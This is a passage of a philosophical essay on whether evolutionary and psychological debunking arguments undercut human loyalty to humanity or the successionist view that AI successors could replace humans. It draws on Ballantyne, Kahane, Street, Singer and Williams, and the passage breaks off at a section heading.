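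To discount a group fully is to decide that its members would have held their view whether or not it was true. Their testimony then multiplies the odds by 1, which changes nothing. She has four options:

| Whose testimony she discounts | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| Both sides' | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| Only the successionists' | 1 to 24 | 0.04 |
| Only their opponents' | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |

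Discounting both sides takes her back to 0.20, where she was before she asked anyone, not to 0.50. Similarly, two unreliable weather forecasts don't make snow in July as likely as not.

Discounting both sides' testimony equally can also favor one side. The probability of the successionist claim nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.20, because the testimony had favored the pro-human side. If both groups' testimony had been equally strong, discounting both would have made no difference. If the successionists had relied more on their supporters, perhaps by pointing to the eminent scientists among them, they would have lost more than the pro-human side.

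Debunking only one side has a much larger effect. The odds that the claim is true are 18 times higher when she discounts only the opponents than when she discounts only the successionists. This gives each camp a strong motive to debunk the other and say nothing about itself. But even if she trusts only the successionists, the claim remains slightly more likely to be false than true, because the first-order arguments weighed against it.

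Most debunking explanations account for only part of what people believe, so full discounting is an extreme case. Suppose she halves the strength of each side's testimony by taking the square root of its factor. The 3 becomes about 1.7, the 6 about 2.4, and the probability is 0.15.

The factor of 6 may look small for a view that most people hold. If a thousand people had each made up their minds independently, and each opinion raised the odds by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Hardly anyone thinks the popularity of the pro-human attitude is evidence that strong, because most people got the attitude from the same few sources, such as their families, their culture and perhaps their genes. The woman allowed for this when she settled on 6. A debunker who now asks her to discount the attitude because everyone got it from the same place may be asking her to make the same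 deduction twice.

### Showing that an opponent is biased

The example assumes that she knows whom to discount. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what would entitle her to discount them. He examines four strategies for showing that an opponent is biased and thinks they work much less often than people suppose.

He calls the crudest one dogmatic dismissal. A successionist reasons that humans aren't special, so his opponent is mistaken in thinking they are. She is as clever and well read as he is and hasn't made a careless slip, so he concludes that her mistake must come from bias. This way he never needs to change his mind about anything, even when arguing with people who know far more than he does. Some defenders of humanity reason the same way when they say that nobody could seriously want our species to end, so successionists must be comforting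 themselves.

The philosopher David Christensen has proposed a requirement that rules this out. Your reason for discounting an opponent must be independent of the reasoning that led you to your own view. In his example, you are at a contest for high-school musicians and are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion, but not on the grounds that Kirsten really was better. You discount it because fathers are poor judges of their own children's playing, which you could have said before anyone played a note. (Cosker-Rowland's suggestion that a debunker needs independent grounds for calling an influence irrelevant is similar.)

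A second strategy relies on overwhelming evidence. Peter van Inwagen concludes that some clever members of the Flat Earth Society, who know all about the photographs from space, must be intellectually perverse. This seems fair, but the strategy works only where the evidence is conclusive, and it isn't clear that any argument in philosophy is. Nobody has comparably strong evidence about whether AI successors would be a good thing.

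The music contest illustrates the strategy Ballantyne finds more promising, which is to identify a factor that usually biases people and show that it applies to your opponent. But suppose, he adds, that Aksel's father judges such contests for a living and is specially trained not to favour his own students. You then can't assume he is biased just because he is the father. You need to know that nothing counteracts the bias, and Ballantyne thinks you must also have looked properly for something that might. People rarely do this, because they expect their opponents to be biased and look only for signs of it. Working at an AI laboratory may give someone a financial interest or a bad conscience, but it may also give him years of experience with systems his critics are guessing about.

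This strategy also depends on knowing what biases people, and our theories about that are rough. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than they really were. People also tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. When a cyclist crashes, we assume he is reckless or unskilled, though he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. Ballantyne adds that the strategy can "explode in our hands" if the same factor applies to us. The wish to be a hero, for example, may apply to both camps.

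The remaining strategy is self-exculpation, in which I reason that one of us is biased and I'm not, so it must be you. The philosopher Richard Fumerton comes close to defending this openly. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than many academics he knows, and that this gives him a more neutral view of many political and philosophical disputes. He admits he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne rather admires his honesty, since most people reason this way but few would say so in print.

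### The bias blind spot

Fumerton may be right about himself, but there is evidence that people are too ready to think the same of themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how prone they were to various biases. Participants rated themselves as less prone than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, and the other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate even after reading about the bias.

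A later test gives an idea of the size of the gap. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 653 Canadians and Americans to rate their own susceptibility to bias and that of the average participant, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 14 biases, they gave themselves an average of 4.20 and the average participant 4.73. The gap appeared for every bias, including three that resemble charges in the dispute over AI successors:

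| Bias | Average participant | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own group | 4.48 | 3.98 |
| Self-interest | 5.08 | 4.66 |
| Joining the bandwagon | 4.80 | 4.08 |

The researchers then told the participants that 70–80% of people consistently rate themselves above average on good qualities, and asked what an objective measure would show about their own answers. Most (58%) said it would match their ratings.

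The usual explanation is that we look for bias in ourselves by introspection and in other people by watching what they do. Introspection is a poor method because most biases leave no trace in consciousness. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet and working out how much fuel she has left. At that height she may be short of oxygen, which would impair her reasoning without her noticing. Rechecking her calculation won't show whether her reasoning is impaired, because the calculation would look fine to her either way, so she needs an oxygen detector.

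The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested this on themselves in a steel chamber, with a pump removing air. Two of them planned to spend an hour at the lowest pressure they could tolerate. Observers outside opened the emergency tap when they saw that the two had turned blue and could hardly stand. The notes from inside the chamber contain an indignant, barely legible entry, "some bastard has turned tap", and the handwriting improves after it.

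Mandel and colleagues compared three explanations to test whether the blind spot comes from a failure of self-knowledge. The first was that people who claim to be less biased than others are right. An earlier study had found that people who scored higher on thinking ability had larger blind spots but generally did no better on tests of bias. The second was the introspection explanation. The third was that the questionnaire creates much of the effect. Participants are told that people show a certain bias and then asked whether the average person shows it. Someone who answers yes may only be repeating the researcher's statement, which implied nothing about her in particular.

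If the questionnaire is responsible, participants' ratings of other people should vary less than their ratings of themselves and fall more often in the upper half of the scale. Both predictions held in the first experiment. About 74% of participants put the average person above the midpoint, while only about 50% put themselves there. Across two experiments with 1,057 people, the results supported this explanation more than the other two.

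So the blind spot may be partly an artefact, which weakens Ballantyne's case against self-exculpation. But that doesn't justify self-exculpation, since anyone who relies on it still needs a reason to think himself unbiased, and introspection isn't a good one. Ballantyne also cites a study that is closer to the dispute about AI. American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did. The students seem to have inferred bias from disagreement, which is dogmatic dismissal again, though some may have opposed the war because they already thought the president was self-interested.

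Trying harder to be fair may not help much. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgment, but some have found that the more people try this, the more they convince themselves they were right. Ballantyne would like something similar to recusal, as when a journal editor with a personal stake lets someone else decide. That would be hard to arrange here, because everyone who could judge whether humans should be replaced is either a human or one of the proposed replacements.

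Ballantyne concludes that we can't discount our opponents as often as we would like, so we should be less confident in our controversial views. In the worked example, this helps the more popular side. If the woman has no good reason to call either group biased, she must count everyone's testimony, and her probability for the successionist claim stays at 0.11. She may raise it to 0.20 only if she has good reason to discount both groups. It would approach an even chance only if she discounted the successionists' opponents alone.

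### What people accept as debunking

People don't always respond to a debunking explanation as its logic requires. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments on this in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*. In the first, 173 American adults read about Michael, who has a brain scan while he thinks about one of his beliefs, for example that there is a God, that germs cause some diseases, or that killing animals for food is wrong. He learns that one region of his brain was active. Some participants read that activity in this region usually goes with true beliefs, others that it usually goes with false ones, and the rest only that it goes with beliefs about religion, science or morality. They then said how this information should affect Michael's confidence in the belief.

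Participants reasonably thought he should become more confident if the region was reliable and less confident if it wasn't. But they also thought he should become somewhat more confident in the third case, where he had learned nothing about whether such beliefs tend to be true.

The later experiments suggested why. People treated an explanation as support for a belief if it described a brain working normally, and as a reason for doubt if it described a malfunction. They seem to use normal functioning as a sign that a process tracks the truth. This is a good rule for eyesight but much less safe for values, because a normal tendency can still fail to track the truth.

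Plunkett and colleagues didn't ask about AI, but their results suggest that the wording of an explanation could affect the dispute more than it should. If a successionist says that evolution gave every healthy person an attachment to other humans, many listeners will probably feel surer of that attachment. If he calls it a "mind virus", the phrase that Jaron Lanier reports, he suggests an illness, and listeners may come to doubt the attachment even though he has told them less about it. The researchers also found evidence that participants' existing beliefs could bias their judgments of such explanations. This is a reason to be careful about judging a debunking argument sound because it persuaded people, or unsound because it only annoyed them.

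### Telling people to their faces

This kind of argument also faces a moral objection. In *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, Smyth (2021) imagines sincerely advising a friend to seem mild and unambitious around her superiors. Someone overhears and tells him he is only saying this because he fears she will get the jobs he wants. Smyth thinks such remarks are always attempts to humiliate, because they present a person as worse and less reliable than he takes himself to be. He does not object to people examining their own motives, or to impersonal arguments about philosophical positions. Jan Kulveit's post mostly stays within these limits, although a successionist who reads it may well take it personally.

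Smyth doesn't think that debunking people is always wrong. He sets four conditions:

- The debunker must be reasonably sure of the hidden motive, and of why it is a bad one.
- He must have a worthwhile aim, such as helping the person to change or warning others about him.
- Debunking must be an effective way to achieve that aim.
- The aim must be valuable enough to justify any harmful side effects.

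A debunker can meet the first condition. If a judge gives black defendants 50% more jail time than others for the same crimes, and nothing else explains the difference, the record is good evidence of racism, whatever the judge says about his motives. But most debunkers have no such record and rely on a feeling that the motive is obvious. The third condition is hard to meet because humiliated people usually become defensive. Smyth suggests it is often better to raise a hidden motive as a possibility, preferably with someone who already trusts you.

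He also shows how an accusation about motives can turn out to be a first-order claim. Suppose students angrily demand that their university fire a professor, and a critic calls them oversensitive "snowflakes". To show that they are oversensitive and not just angry, the critic may argue that the professor did nothing wrong. But then the dispute is about what the professor did, not the students' psychology. Similarly, a critic who tells someone that she is too attached to her own species assumes that humans matter less than she thinks, which is the point in dispute.

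If Larry Page meant "specieist" as a diagnosis, it does badly by Smyth's standards. It didn't change Elon Musk's mind, and if Musk's testimony is right, it led him to help found OpenAI, a result Page is unlikely to have intended.

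## Does impartial concern escape debunking when loyalty to humans does not?

Page's insult would be more damaging if successionists could show that their values, unlike Musk's, don't come from a bias. Their best candidate is impartial concern, the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) argues that this principle survives evolutionary debunking and that favouritism towards oneself and one's own does not. The paper isn't about AI, but a successionist can borrow its argument. If the argument works, debunking undermines pro-human attitudes more than successionist ones.

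### An accident of reason

The argument began as a solution to a problem raised by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought it self-evident that each person should do what is best for herself (rational egoism), and also that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe" (universal benevolence). The two principles often conflict, and Sidgwick despaired of finding a rational way to choose between them.

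De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to choose by asking where each principle comes from. Concern for oneself and one's relatives helped our ancestors to leave descendants, so we would have it whether or not it was justified. Universal benevolence would have been a handicap, because anyone who gave food and time to strangers had less for her own children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that natural selection can't explain why people believe in it, and that reason does. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also lets people discover truths that don't help them survive, such as those of higher mathematics.

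Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, quotes the three conditions that they set for an intuition to be as reliable as possible:

- Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers independently agree.
- No plausible explanation traces it to evolution or to another off-track process.

They believe universal benevolence meets all three. They cite versions of the Golden Rule in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist writings as evidence of agreement.

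Universal benevolence covers all sentient beings, so a successionist only has to extend it to machines. He can argue that if natural selection explains why sympathy tends to stop at the family, some similar bias probably explains why it stops at humanity. A person free of both biases would give a machine's happiness the same weight as her neighbour's, provided the machine could be happy.

But the argument protects more of the pro-human attitude than he would like. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) write that they would expect evolution to produce concern for ourselves, our kin, people we can cooperate with, and the other members of a small group, typically of no more than 200. They would expect no concern for outsiders who offer no prospect of cooperation. Nearly all of the eight billion people alive are outsiders in this sense, and so is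 everyone who will be born in the year 2500. Wanting all of them to have a future goes almost as far beyond what evolution favoured as wanting one for machines too.

The successionist could answer that reasoning led the pro-human person to care about all humans, and bias kept her from extending that concern beyond them. That may be true, but favouritism towards kin would have limited her concern to a much smaller group. The successionist needs a separate explanation for why her concern stops at the species, and the explanations psychologists have tested so far account for only part of this.

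### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality but not universal benevolence. He thinks that using this difference to defend impartiality is still self-defeating. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what that good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content". They favour the theory that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which is at least as easy to explain by evolution as any other belief about value. Kahane quotes Sharon Street, who points out that a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants.

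This leaves them with a dilemma:

- Suppose that an evolutionary origin discredits partiality. Then it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and impartiality survives with nothing to distribute.
- Suppose instead that we can defend the belief that suffering is bad despite its origin. Then a parent can defend her partiality to her children in the same way.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already given a brief answer. They wrote that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one theory to another. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then learn that they think him great only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great in any way, rather than resume their disagreement.

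Kahane considers several other ways to defend the belief that pain is bad against debunking, and each would also help defend partiality. One is to deny that evolution shaped our beliefs about pain. This is implausible, and it would also weaken the case against partiality. A tendency to put your own good first helps you survive only if you have some idea of what is good for you, so evolution must have favoured the tendency and the idea together. Another is to say that reason independently confirms what evolution led us to believe about pain. Many people would say the same about their special duties to their children. A third is to take it as given that pain is bad, and then explain why evolution would have led us to that truth, but a mother could equally take it as given that she owes her daughter more than she owes a stranger.

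The last way to escape debunking is to give up the idea that values are independent of our attitudes. An evolutionary origin then threatens neither the belief that pain is bad nor partiality. And if values come from what people care about, they are unlikely to be impartial, because people aren't. Kahane thinks many people would find it far more attractive to keep the belief that pain is bad and give up universal benevolence, and he wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer might agree.

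Kahane made a related point in his earlier paper on debunking, against the idea that reasoning can purify a concern that evolution gave us. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone complains that this is arbitrary, because his grass isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if it is pointless to count the grass in one backyard, it is pointless to count it everywhere. Similarly, if our concern for the people close to us is discredited by its origin, we can't justify it by extending it to everyone.

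The comparison with counting grass would be unfair to someone who thinks that caring about your neighbours is worthwhile, because for her, extending that concern might well be an improvement. It is fair to a successionist who has just argued that evolution discredits such concern, because his argument already treats it as no more worthwhile than counting grass.

Kahane makes the same objection to the philosopher Joshua Greene, who finds it uncomfortable to say that we may ignore starving children far away merely because our ancestors never met anyone far away. Kahane replies that we could remove the inconsistency by caring about all children or about none. Evolution explains why we care about any of them, so it gives us no reason to prefer caring about all. A woman who cares about her neighbours and not about machines may be inconsistent too, but her evolutionary history doesn't show whether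 she should care about both or neither.

### Rescuing the badness of pain

The dilemma depends on the claim that evolution explains away our belief that pain is bad. Bramble (2017) disputes this claim in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid injury, and believing that pain is bad for it would add little to that motive. The belief might even do harm by making the animal seek immediate relief instead of looking after its young.

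Kahane could reply that evolution made us hate pain, and that our belief that pain is bad grew out of that hatred. Bramble suggests that animals may have hated the feeling of pain from the start, because it really is bad and even a simple creature that feels it can tell. Evolution would then have favoured animals in which injury happened to produce that feeling. We tend to assume instead that injuries always produced it, and that evolution weeded out the animals that didn't mind it.

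Bramble admits that the painfulness of injury and the hatred of pain might have evolved together, which would make the debunking explanation work after all. He finds this implausible because any feeling would then have served equally well, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred. This isn't very convincing, because a feeling that evolved to be intolerable would presumably also seem to deserve hatred. Bramble answers that we want many things not to happen without finding them awful in the way that pain is awful. That is true, but it is hard to know what it implies about the first animals that felt anything. If he is right, successionists can again rely on the premise that suffering matters, and so can anyone who objects to the suffering of the people to be replaced.

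A utilitarian can also escape the dilemma by treating morality and well-being differently. On this hybrid view, the requirement to count everyone's good equally is an objective truth that we grasp by reason, but what is good *for* someone depends on what she wants or likes. Pain is bad for us because we dislike it, and it doesn't matter that evolution gave us the dislike. If we had evolved to want pain, it would have been good for us. The distinction has some independent support. It sounds odd to call something good for a person who would never want or enjoy it, however well informed she was, but a murder is wrong whatever the murderer wants.

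The hybrid view is probably the best reply to Kahane, but it suits successionists badly. If people's good consists in getting what they want, then impartial concern has to count their wish for humanity to continue. About two-thirds of the people in Coleman's surveys said that human extinction would be bad, and on this view it doesn't matter whether that attitude comes from evolution, upbringing or anything else. A successionist could try to exclude wishes about what happens after one's own death, but would then need to explain why those wishes don't count when others do.

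### Could evolution explain impartiality too?

Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, challenges the claim that Kahane had granted. He argues that evolution would lead us to expect something like altruism towards kin, rather than egoism or universal benevolence. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane said he would not lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. This differs from egoism because he would die for others, and from universal benevolence because he favours relatives. Egoism may extend an evolved concern for oneself, but benevolence may likewise extend an evolved concern for others, so starting from an evolved concern discredits both or neither.

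Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that egoism is closer than benevolence to what evolution would favour, because looking after yourself usually helps your genes to survive, while making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't. This seems right and gives benevolence some advantage over egoism. But they describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive", and a successionist needs it to discredit loyalty to humanity, which is much less selfish than egoism.

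In the same exchange, Hooker's *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016) defends parts of ordinary morality. He argues that most people think you should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative, and that evolution would hardly favour this judgment. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the judgment follows from universal benevolence, because it puts the larger benefit first. To defend partiality, Hooker would need a case in which the old relative should come before a stranger who would benefit even more. They would explain that judgment by saying that we learn our morals from our parents and elders, who gain if we favour them. That may be so, but this explanation is cultural, not evolutionary. If cultural explanations can discredit partiality, its critics must show that such explanations don't also discredit impartiality.

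To escape debunking, impartial concern also has to survive other possible evolutionary explanations. FitzPatrick (2017) offers one in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*. Indiscriminate sympathy may have been simpler for evolution to produce than sympathy aimed only at kin, and in a small group most of the people who benefited would have been relatives or partners anyway. Concern for distant strangers would then be an old disposition misfiring, and moral reasoning would have made it more consistent without making it more reliable.

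FitzPatrick doesn't claim this happened, but he argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept equally speculative explanations of partiality. If a possible explanation is enough to discredit a belief, then their own belief in impartial concern is open to doubt. If it isn't enough, their case against other people's beliefs is weakened. Kahane, who also has doubts about the evolutionary claims, observes that philosophers' opinions about what evolution can explain tend to fit the moral views they already held.

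### Where impartial concern came from

Cofnas complains that de Lazari-Radek and Singer promise to rule out evolution and every other off-track process but discuss only evolution. He offers a detailed cultural explanation that combines empathy, self-interest, the wish to be consistent, and a tendency to care about outsiders more when we feel safe and less when we feel threatened.

Cofnas applies these to Britain in the late eighteenth century, where Jeremy Bentham formulated the principle of utility in 1780. Britain had won the Seven Years' War, its navy protected it from invasion, and it was growing rich. Its growing trade with other nations also gave people a selfish reason to want foreigners alive. Immanuel Kant remarked at the time that the spirit of commerce can't coexist with war. Under these conditions, Cofnas argues, some people began to sympathize with foreigners and even animals,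 and then had to reconcile that sympathy with colonialism and cruelty to animals.

Philosophers who rejected Christianity couldn't say that only humans had souls. They couldn't easily appeal to reason either, since, as Bentham pointed out, a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Bentham instead proposed the capacity to suffer as the basis for moral concern. Cofnas thinks this answer succeeded because signs of suffering in any creature arouse our empathy. He adds that making people's feelings consistent doesn't make the result more trustworthy if those feelings were unreliable to begin with, and he cites Kahane's blades of grass example.

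Some people also came to impartiality through religion. Many of Bentham's contemporaries believed that all people were equal before God, and that belief may have influenced utilitarianism, as Nietzsche would have suspected. In China in the fourth century BCE, Mozi taught that we should care for everyone as we care for ourselves, because Heaven is impartial. If there is no such Heaven, his reasoning was probably off-track. In another chapter, Cofnas tries to explain why so many societies have moved towards liberal values in general. His explanation is that many people gain from these values, and that people empathize with each other more easily as their societies grow richer and less violent.

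Cofnas calls his account of universal benevolence a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that it shows how the belief could have arisen from known causes, not that it did. Mozi does not fit the part of the account that appeals to safety well, because he lived during China's Warring States period. The religious explanation covers him, but an account with enough separate explanations could fit anyone. By the standard that Cosker-Rowland defends, this does not give us good reason to think impartiality unreliable.

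Cofnas has a stronger case against the claim that careful thinkers everywhere agree on impartial concern. The Golden Rule doesn't ask anyone to maximize the good of all sentient beings, and Jesus applied it to people. Confucians firmly rejected impartial concern, and Mencius called Mozi a beast for advocating it. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, as utilitarians do. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the paper it discusses, also finds that these traditions' teachings about helping others are very far from utilitarianism.

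The influence of safety and threat is the part of this explanation most relevant to AI. If people narrow their moral circle when they feel threatened, people who fear AI will tend to exclude it, and people who feel safe will be more willing to include it. This fits the finding that bias against AI systems is associated with seeing AI as a threat. But neither fear nor a feeling of safety is evidence about whether a machine has interests, so this mechanism would count against both attitudes.

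Prestige may also play a part. Some people who admire the heroes of the civil rights movement may hope that later generations will admire them for being early to extend moral concern to machines. That would be an off-track reason for the concern, but it is still a guess that this hope helps explain successionism. Prestige also can't explain the reformers whose contemporaries despised them.

### What makes a mind valuable?

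Impartiality means that equal interests count equally. Even if its origins gave us no reason to doubt it, successionism would need a second premise about which things have interests and why a future full of machines would contain more of what matters than a future full of people. Successionists appeal to consciousness, intelligence, or the growth and spread of life, but the tendency to value each of these has its own origins, which could also be open to debunking.

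Dan Faggella's appeal to conscious bliss and Derek Shiller's appeal to well-being both rely on the belief that pleasure is good. Faggella and Shiller therefore face Kahane's dilemma directly and need something like Bramble's reply or the hybrid view to escape it.

Larry Page thought that consciousness was a distraction and that the best kinds of intelligence would win. People have often ranked others by intelligence when they stood to gain from it. Cofnas mentions that John Stuart Mill defended colonial rule by arguing that some races were still in their "nonage", or childhood, and would benefit from being governed by their superiors. Mill's misuse of the criterion doesn't make it wrong. But researchers who have won jobs and admiration by being clever should ask whether they would value intelligence so highly if they had less of it.

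Page also wanted life to spread through the galaxy. That wish looks at least as easy to debunk as loyalty to all of humanity. Our ancestors were the organisms that spread, and Street argues that creatures who judge life to be valuable tend to leave more descendants than creatures who cherish death. So one would expect us to have something like an admiration for growth and expansion, whether or not expansion is good.

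A successionist could avoid all this by choosing a value that natural selection did not favor. Kahane says that the theories of the good life most likely to survive debunking are strange ones, such as the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, celibate communion with God, or a Nietzschean ideal on which people might even revel in pain. Machines could be very good at contemplation, since they could continue for a very long time without bodily needs interrupting them, and there would again be a good to distribute impartially. But a successionist who defended replacement in this way would have to stop believing that suffering is bad, including the suffering of mistreated machines. Kahane also warns that these theories may have off-track origins too, for instance because they served some social purpose.

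### Impartiality includes humans

Even if the successionist finds a second premise he can defend, impartial concern doesn't by itself support replacement, because it also covers the people who would be replaced. If a machine's interest in continuing to exist counts as much as a human's, the interests of eight billion humans still count against replacing them.

Impartiality can be very demanding. Singer and de Lazari-Radek discuss an example of Derek Parfit's in which, after a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. They hold that we always have most reason to do what is impartially best, so you should save the stranger. They would presumably say the same if the stranger were a conscious machine with a thousand good years ahead of it. Many defenders of humanity would refuse, and here they really disagree with a consistent utilitarian. But the example depends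 on one of the two having to drown. Humans and machines might be able to share the Earth, or the machines could have the rest of the galaxy, so an impartial person would first ask whether there was room for both.

Crisp has come to doubt egoism for reasons that have little to do with evolution, and these reasons give the successionist a better argument than debunking does. He imagines two distant planets. The inhabitants of one sacrifice value for no reason, and the inhabitants of the other sacrifice their own good for others, giving no weight to whose good it is. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. The fact that a benefit would be *mine* seems to him a less secure basis for a judgment than the fact that it would be larger. A successionist can say the same about the fact that a future would be *ours*. This is a first-order argument, so a defender of humanity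 has to answer it wherever her loyalty came from.

She can answer that Crisp's principle is modest. He finds it undeniable that there is a reason to produce more happiness, other things being equal, but he adds that rights, desert or the value of partiality may outweigh that reason. She can agree that happy machines would be better than miserable ones, and that it would be good to fill an empty planet with happy ones. But Earth is already inhabited, so other things are not equal there.

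## Can a preference be debunked if it makes no claim to truth?

A defender of humanity may not need to answer Crisp, because his principle is about what there is reason to do and she may never have made a claim of that kind. She may simply want people to exist in a thousand years, as she might want her village to keep its pub. A belief with an off-track cause can be right only by luck, but a wish isn't right or wrong about anything, so it is hard to see how a debunking argument could undermine it. If the pro-human attitude is a wish and successionism is a claim, debunking threatens only successionism.

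Kahane thinks that people who use debunking arguments in ethics tend to overlook an assumption behind them. The objection that evolution doesn't track the truth about value assumes that there is such a truth, independent of what we care about, a view Kahane calls objectivism. People who reject objectivism think that our deepest concerns are what make things valuable, so there is no independent truth for those concerns to get wrong. Kahane's example is Bernard Williams, who rejected both utilitarianism and objectivism. Kahane says that Williams had no reason to be impressed by Joshua Greene and Peter Singer's evolutionary explanations of anti-utilitarian intuitions.

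Kahane points out that this has odd consequences. Suppose a student believes that the end of humanity would be terrible, and has always assumed that values come from us. Then a philosophy course persuades her that values are objective. She has learned nothing new about people or machines, but she now has to worry about where her belief came from.

The villager doesn't have that worry, because she believes nothing about the value of humanity and doesn't care whether objectivism is true. The student's belief is safe from debunking only if badness depends on what people care about. To defend that view, she needs an argument against objective values. Sharon Street offers one that starts from evolution.

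### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) addresses philosophers who think some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Natural selection had an enormous influence on what we value, and she asks these philosophers how that influence is related to the independent truths they believe in.

Realists about value can say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We would reach Bermuda, or hold the right values, only by chance. One reply is that people have also done some steering, since they have reflected on their values for thousands of years. Street answers that we can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, so if evolution distorted all the ones we started with, it also distorted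 the ones we use to correct them.

The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize what was really good. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. A parent who feels that a child's crying calls for help will help, and so will have more surviving children, whether or not the feeling is correct. The feeling prompts a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. This explanation doesn't need any independent truths about value. Street thinks it is also clearer and better explains why we have these values and not others.

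Street finds it far-fetched to conclude from this that we know almost nothing about what matters, since we know that it is bad to break our bones. She instead gives up the assumption that value is independent of us. On her view, evolution and culture gave us a large set of starting attitudes, and what is valuable depends on which of them survive scrutiny in light of the others. It is then no coincidence that our values are roughly the ones evolution would have given us. Her dilemma therefore counts against the theory that value is independent of us, but does little to undermine the values themselves.

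Whether this is the right response depends on whether you are surer that broken bones are bad or that badness is independent of us. Most people are probably surer that broken bones are bad. But Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that objectivists don't have to choose. He argues that they have a tenable answer to Street whether a given claim about value is true or false, so her dilemma adds nothing to existing doubts about how we know what is valuable.

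Even if Street is right, her argument doesn't favour the pro-human side. It protects the belief that happiness matters just as well as it protects loyalty to one's species, and successionists can use it too if they stop claiming that their view is objectively true. She also says that nothing was valuable before life began, and that value arose because creatures started to value things. Machines that valued things would presumably create more value, by their own standards if not by ours.

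### Taking the human side

Williams defended loyalty to humans in a lecture that became his essay "The Human Prejudice". In a description of the lecture carried by the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that some philosophers attack this loyalty as a prejudice similar to racism. He thought that their view rested on "a deep misconception" and that they were trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

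According to a university course outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, Williams's main point is that partiality to humanity doesn't require a belief in our absolute importance. A critic might object that the universe doesn't rank humans above anything else. Williams agrees, since he thinks there is no cosmic point of view and therefore no test of cosmic significance for us to pass or fail. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to people who favour humans without believing in such a ranking.

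Williams notes that a belief in our cosmic importance can be flattering, as when people think humanity is splendidly important, or unflattering, as when they think that what ultimately matters is how wretchedly it has fallen. Musk's talk of a precious flicker of light in the universe is close to the flattering version. A successionist who thinks our crimes have disqualified us from inheriting the galaxy is close to the unflattering one. If Williams is right, both would have to give up their claims, but Musk could go on liking humanity.

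The essay also contains an alien story, with a different point from Scott Alexander's. Williams's aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-seeing, and they conclude that things here will never improve until someone removes us. Alexander would object that the aliens have no right to remove us. Williams thinks the question for any human tempted to agree with the aliens is which side that person is on.

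Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, comes closer to stating a bare preference. Successionists often ask her why her definition of value should require biological humans. She says this misses the point, and agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, which she describes as a preference hardwired by biology. She also prefers her family to other people with similar traits, and wouldn't let anyone sterilize or kill them to make room for smarter, kinder and happier replacements.

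In her replies to readers, she accepts that she therefore has no reason to think her preferences match "the right thing to do". She says it would be weird to tell someone else that he should prefer her family to his own. She expects most people to want their descendants to exist and hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end, but she doesn't say that anyone who feels differently has made a mistake.

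An evolutionary explanation is no objection to Panickssery, because she offers it herself. Successionists usually claim more. For example, *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian who takes the long view should give weight to all sentient beings, and so would have no inherent preference for a future dominated by humans. Someone who goes further and says that a world of AI minds would be *objectively* better is wrong if there are no objective values, and nobody needs to debunk him. If there are objective values, he has to explain how he came to know about them, and Street's question about the wind and tides applies to him.

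### Simply preferring machines

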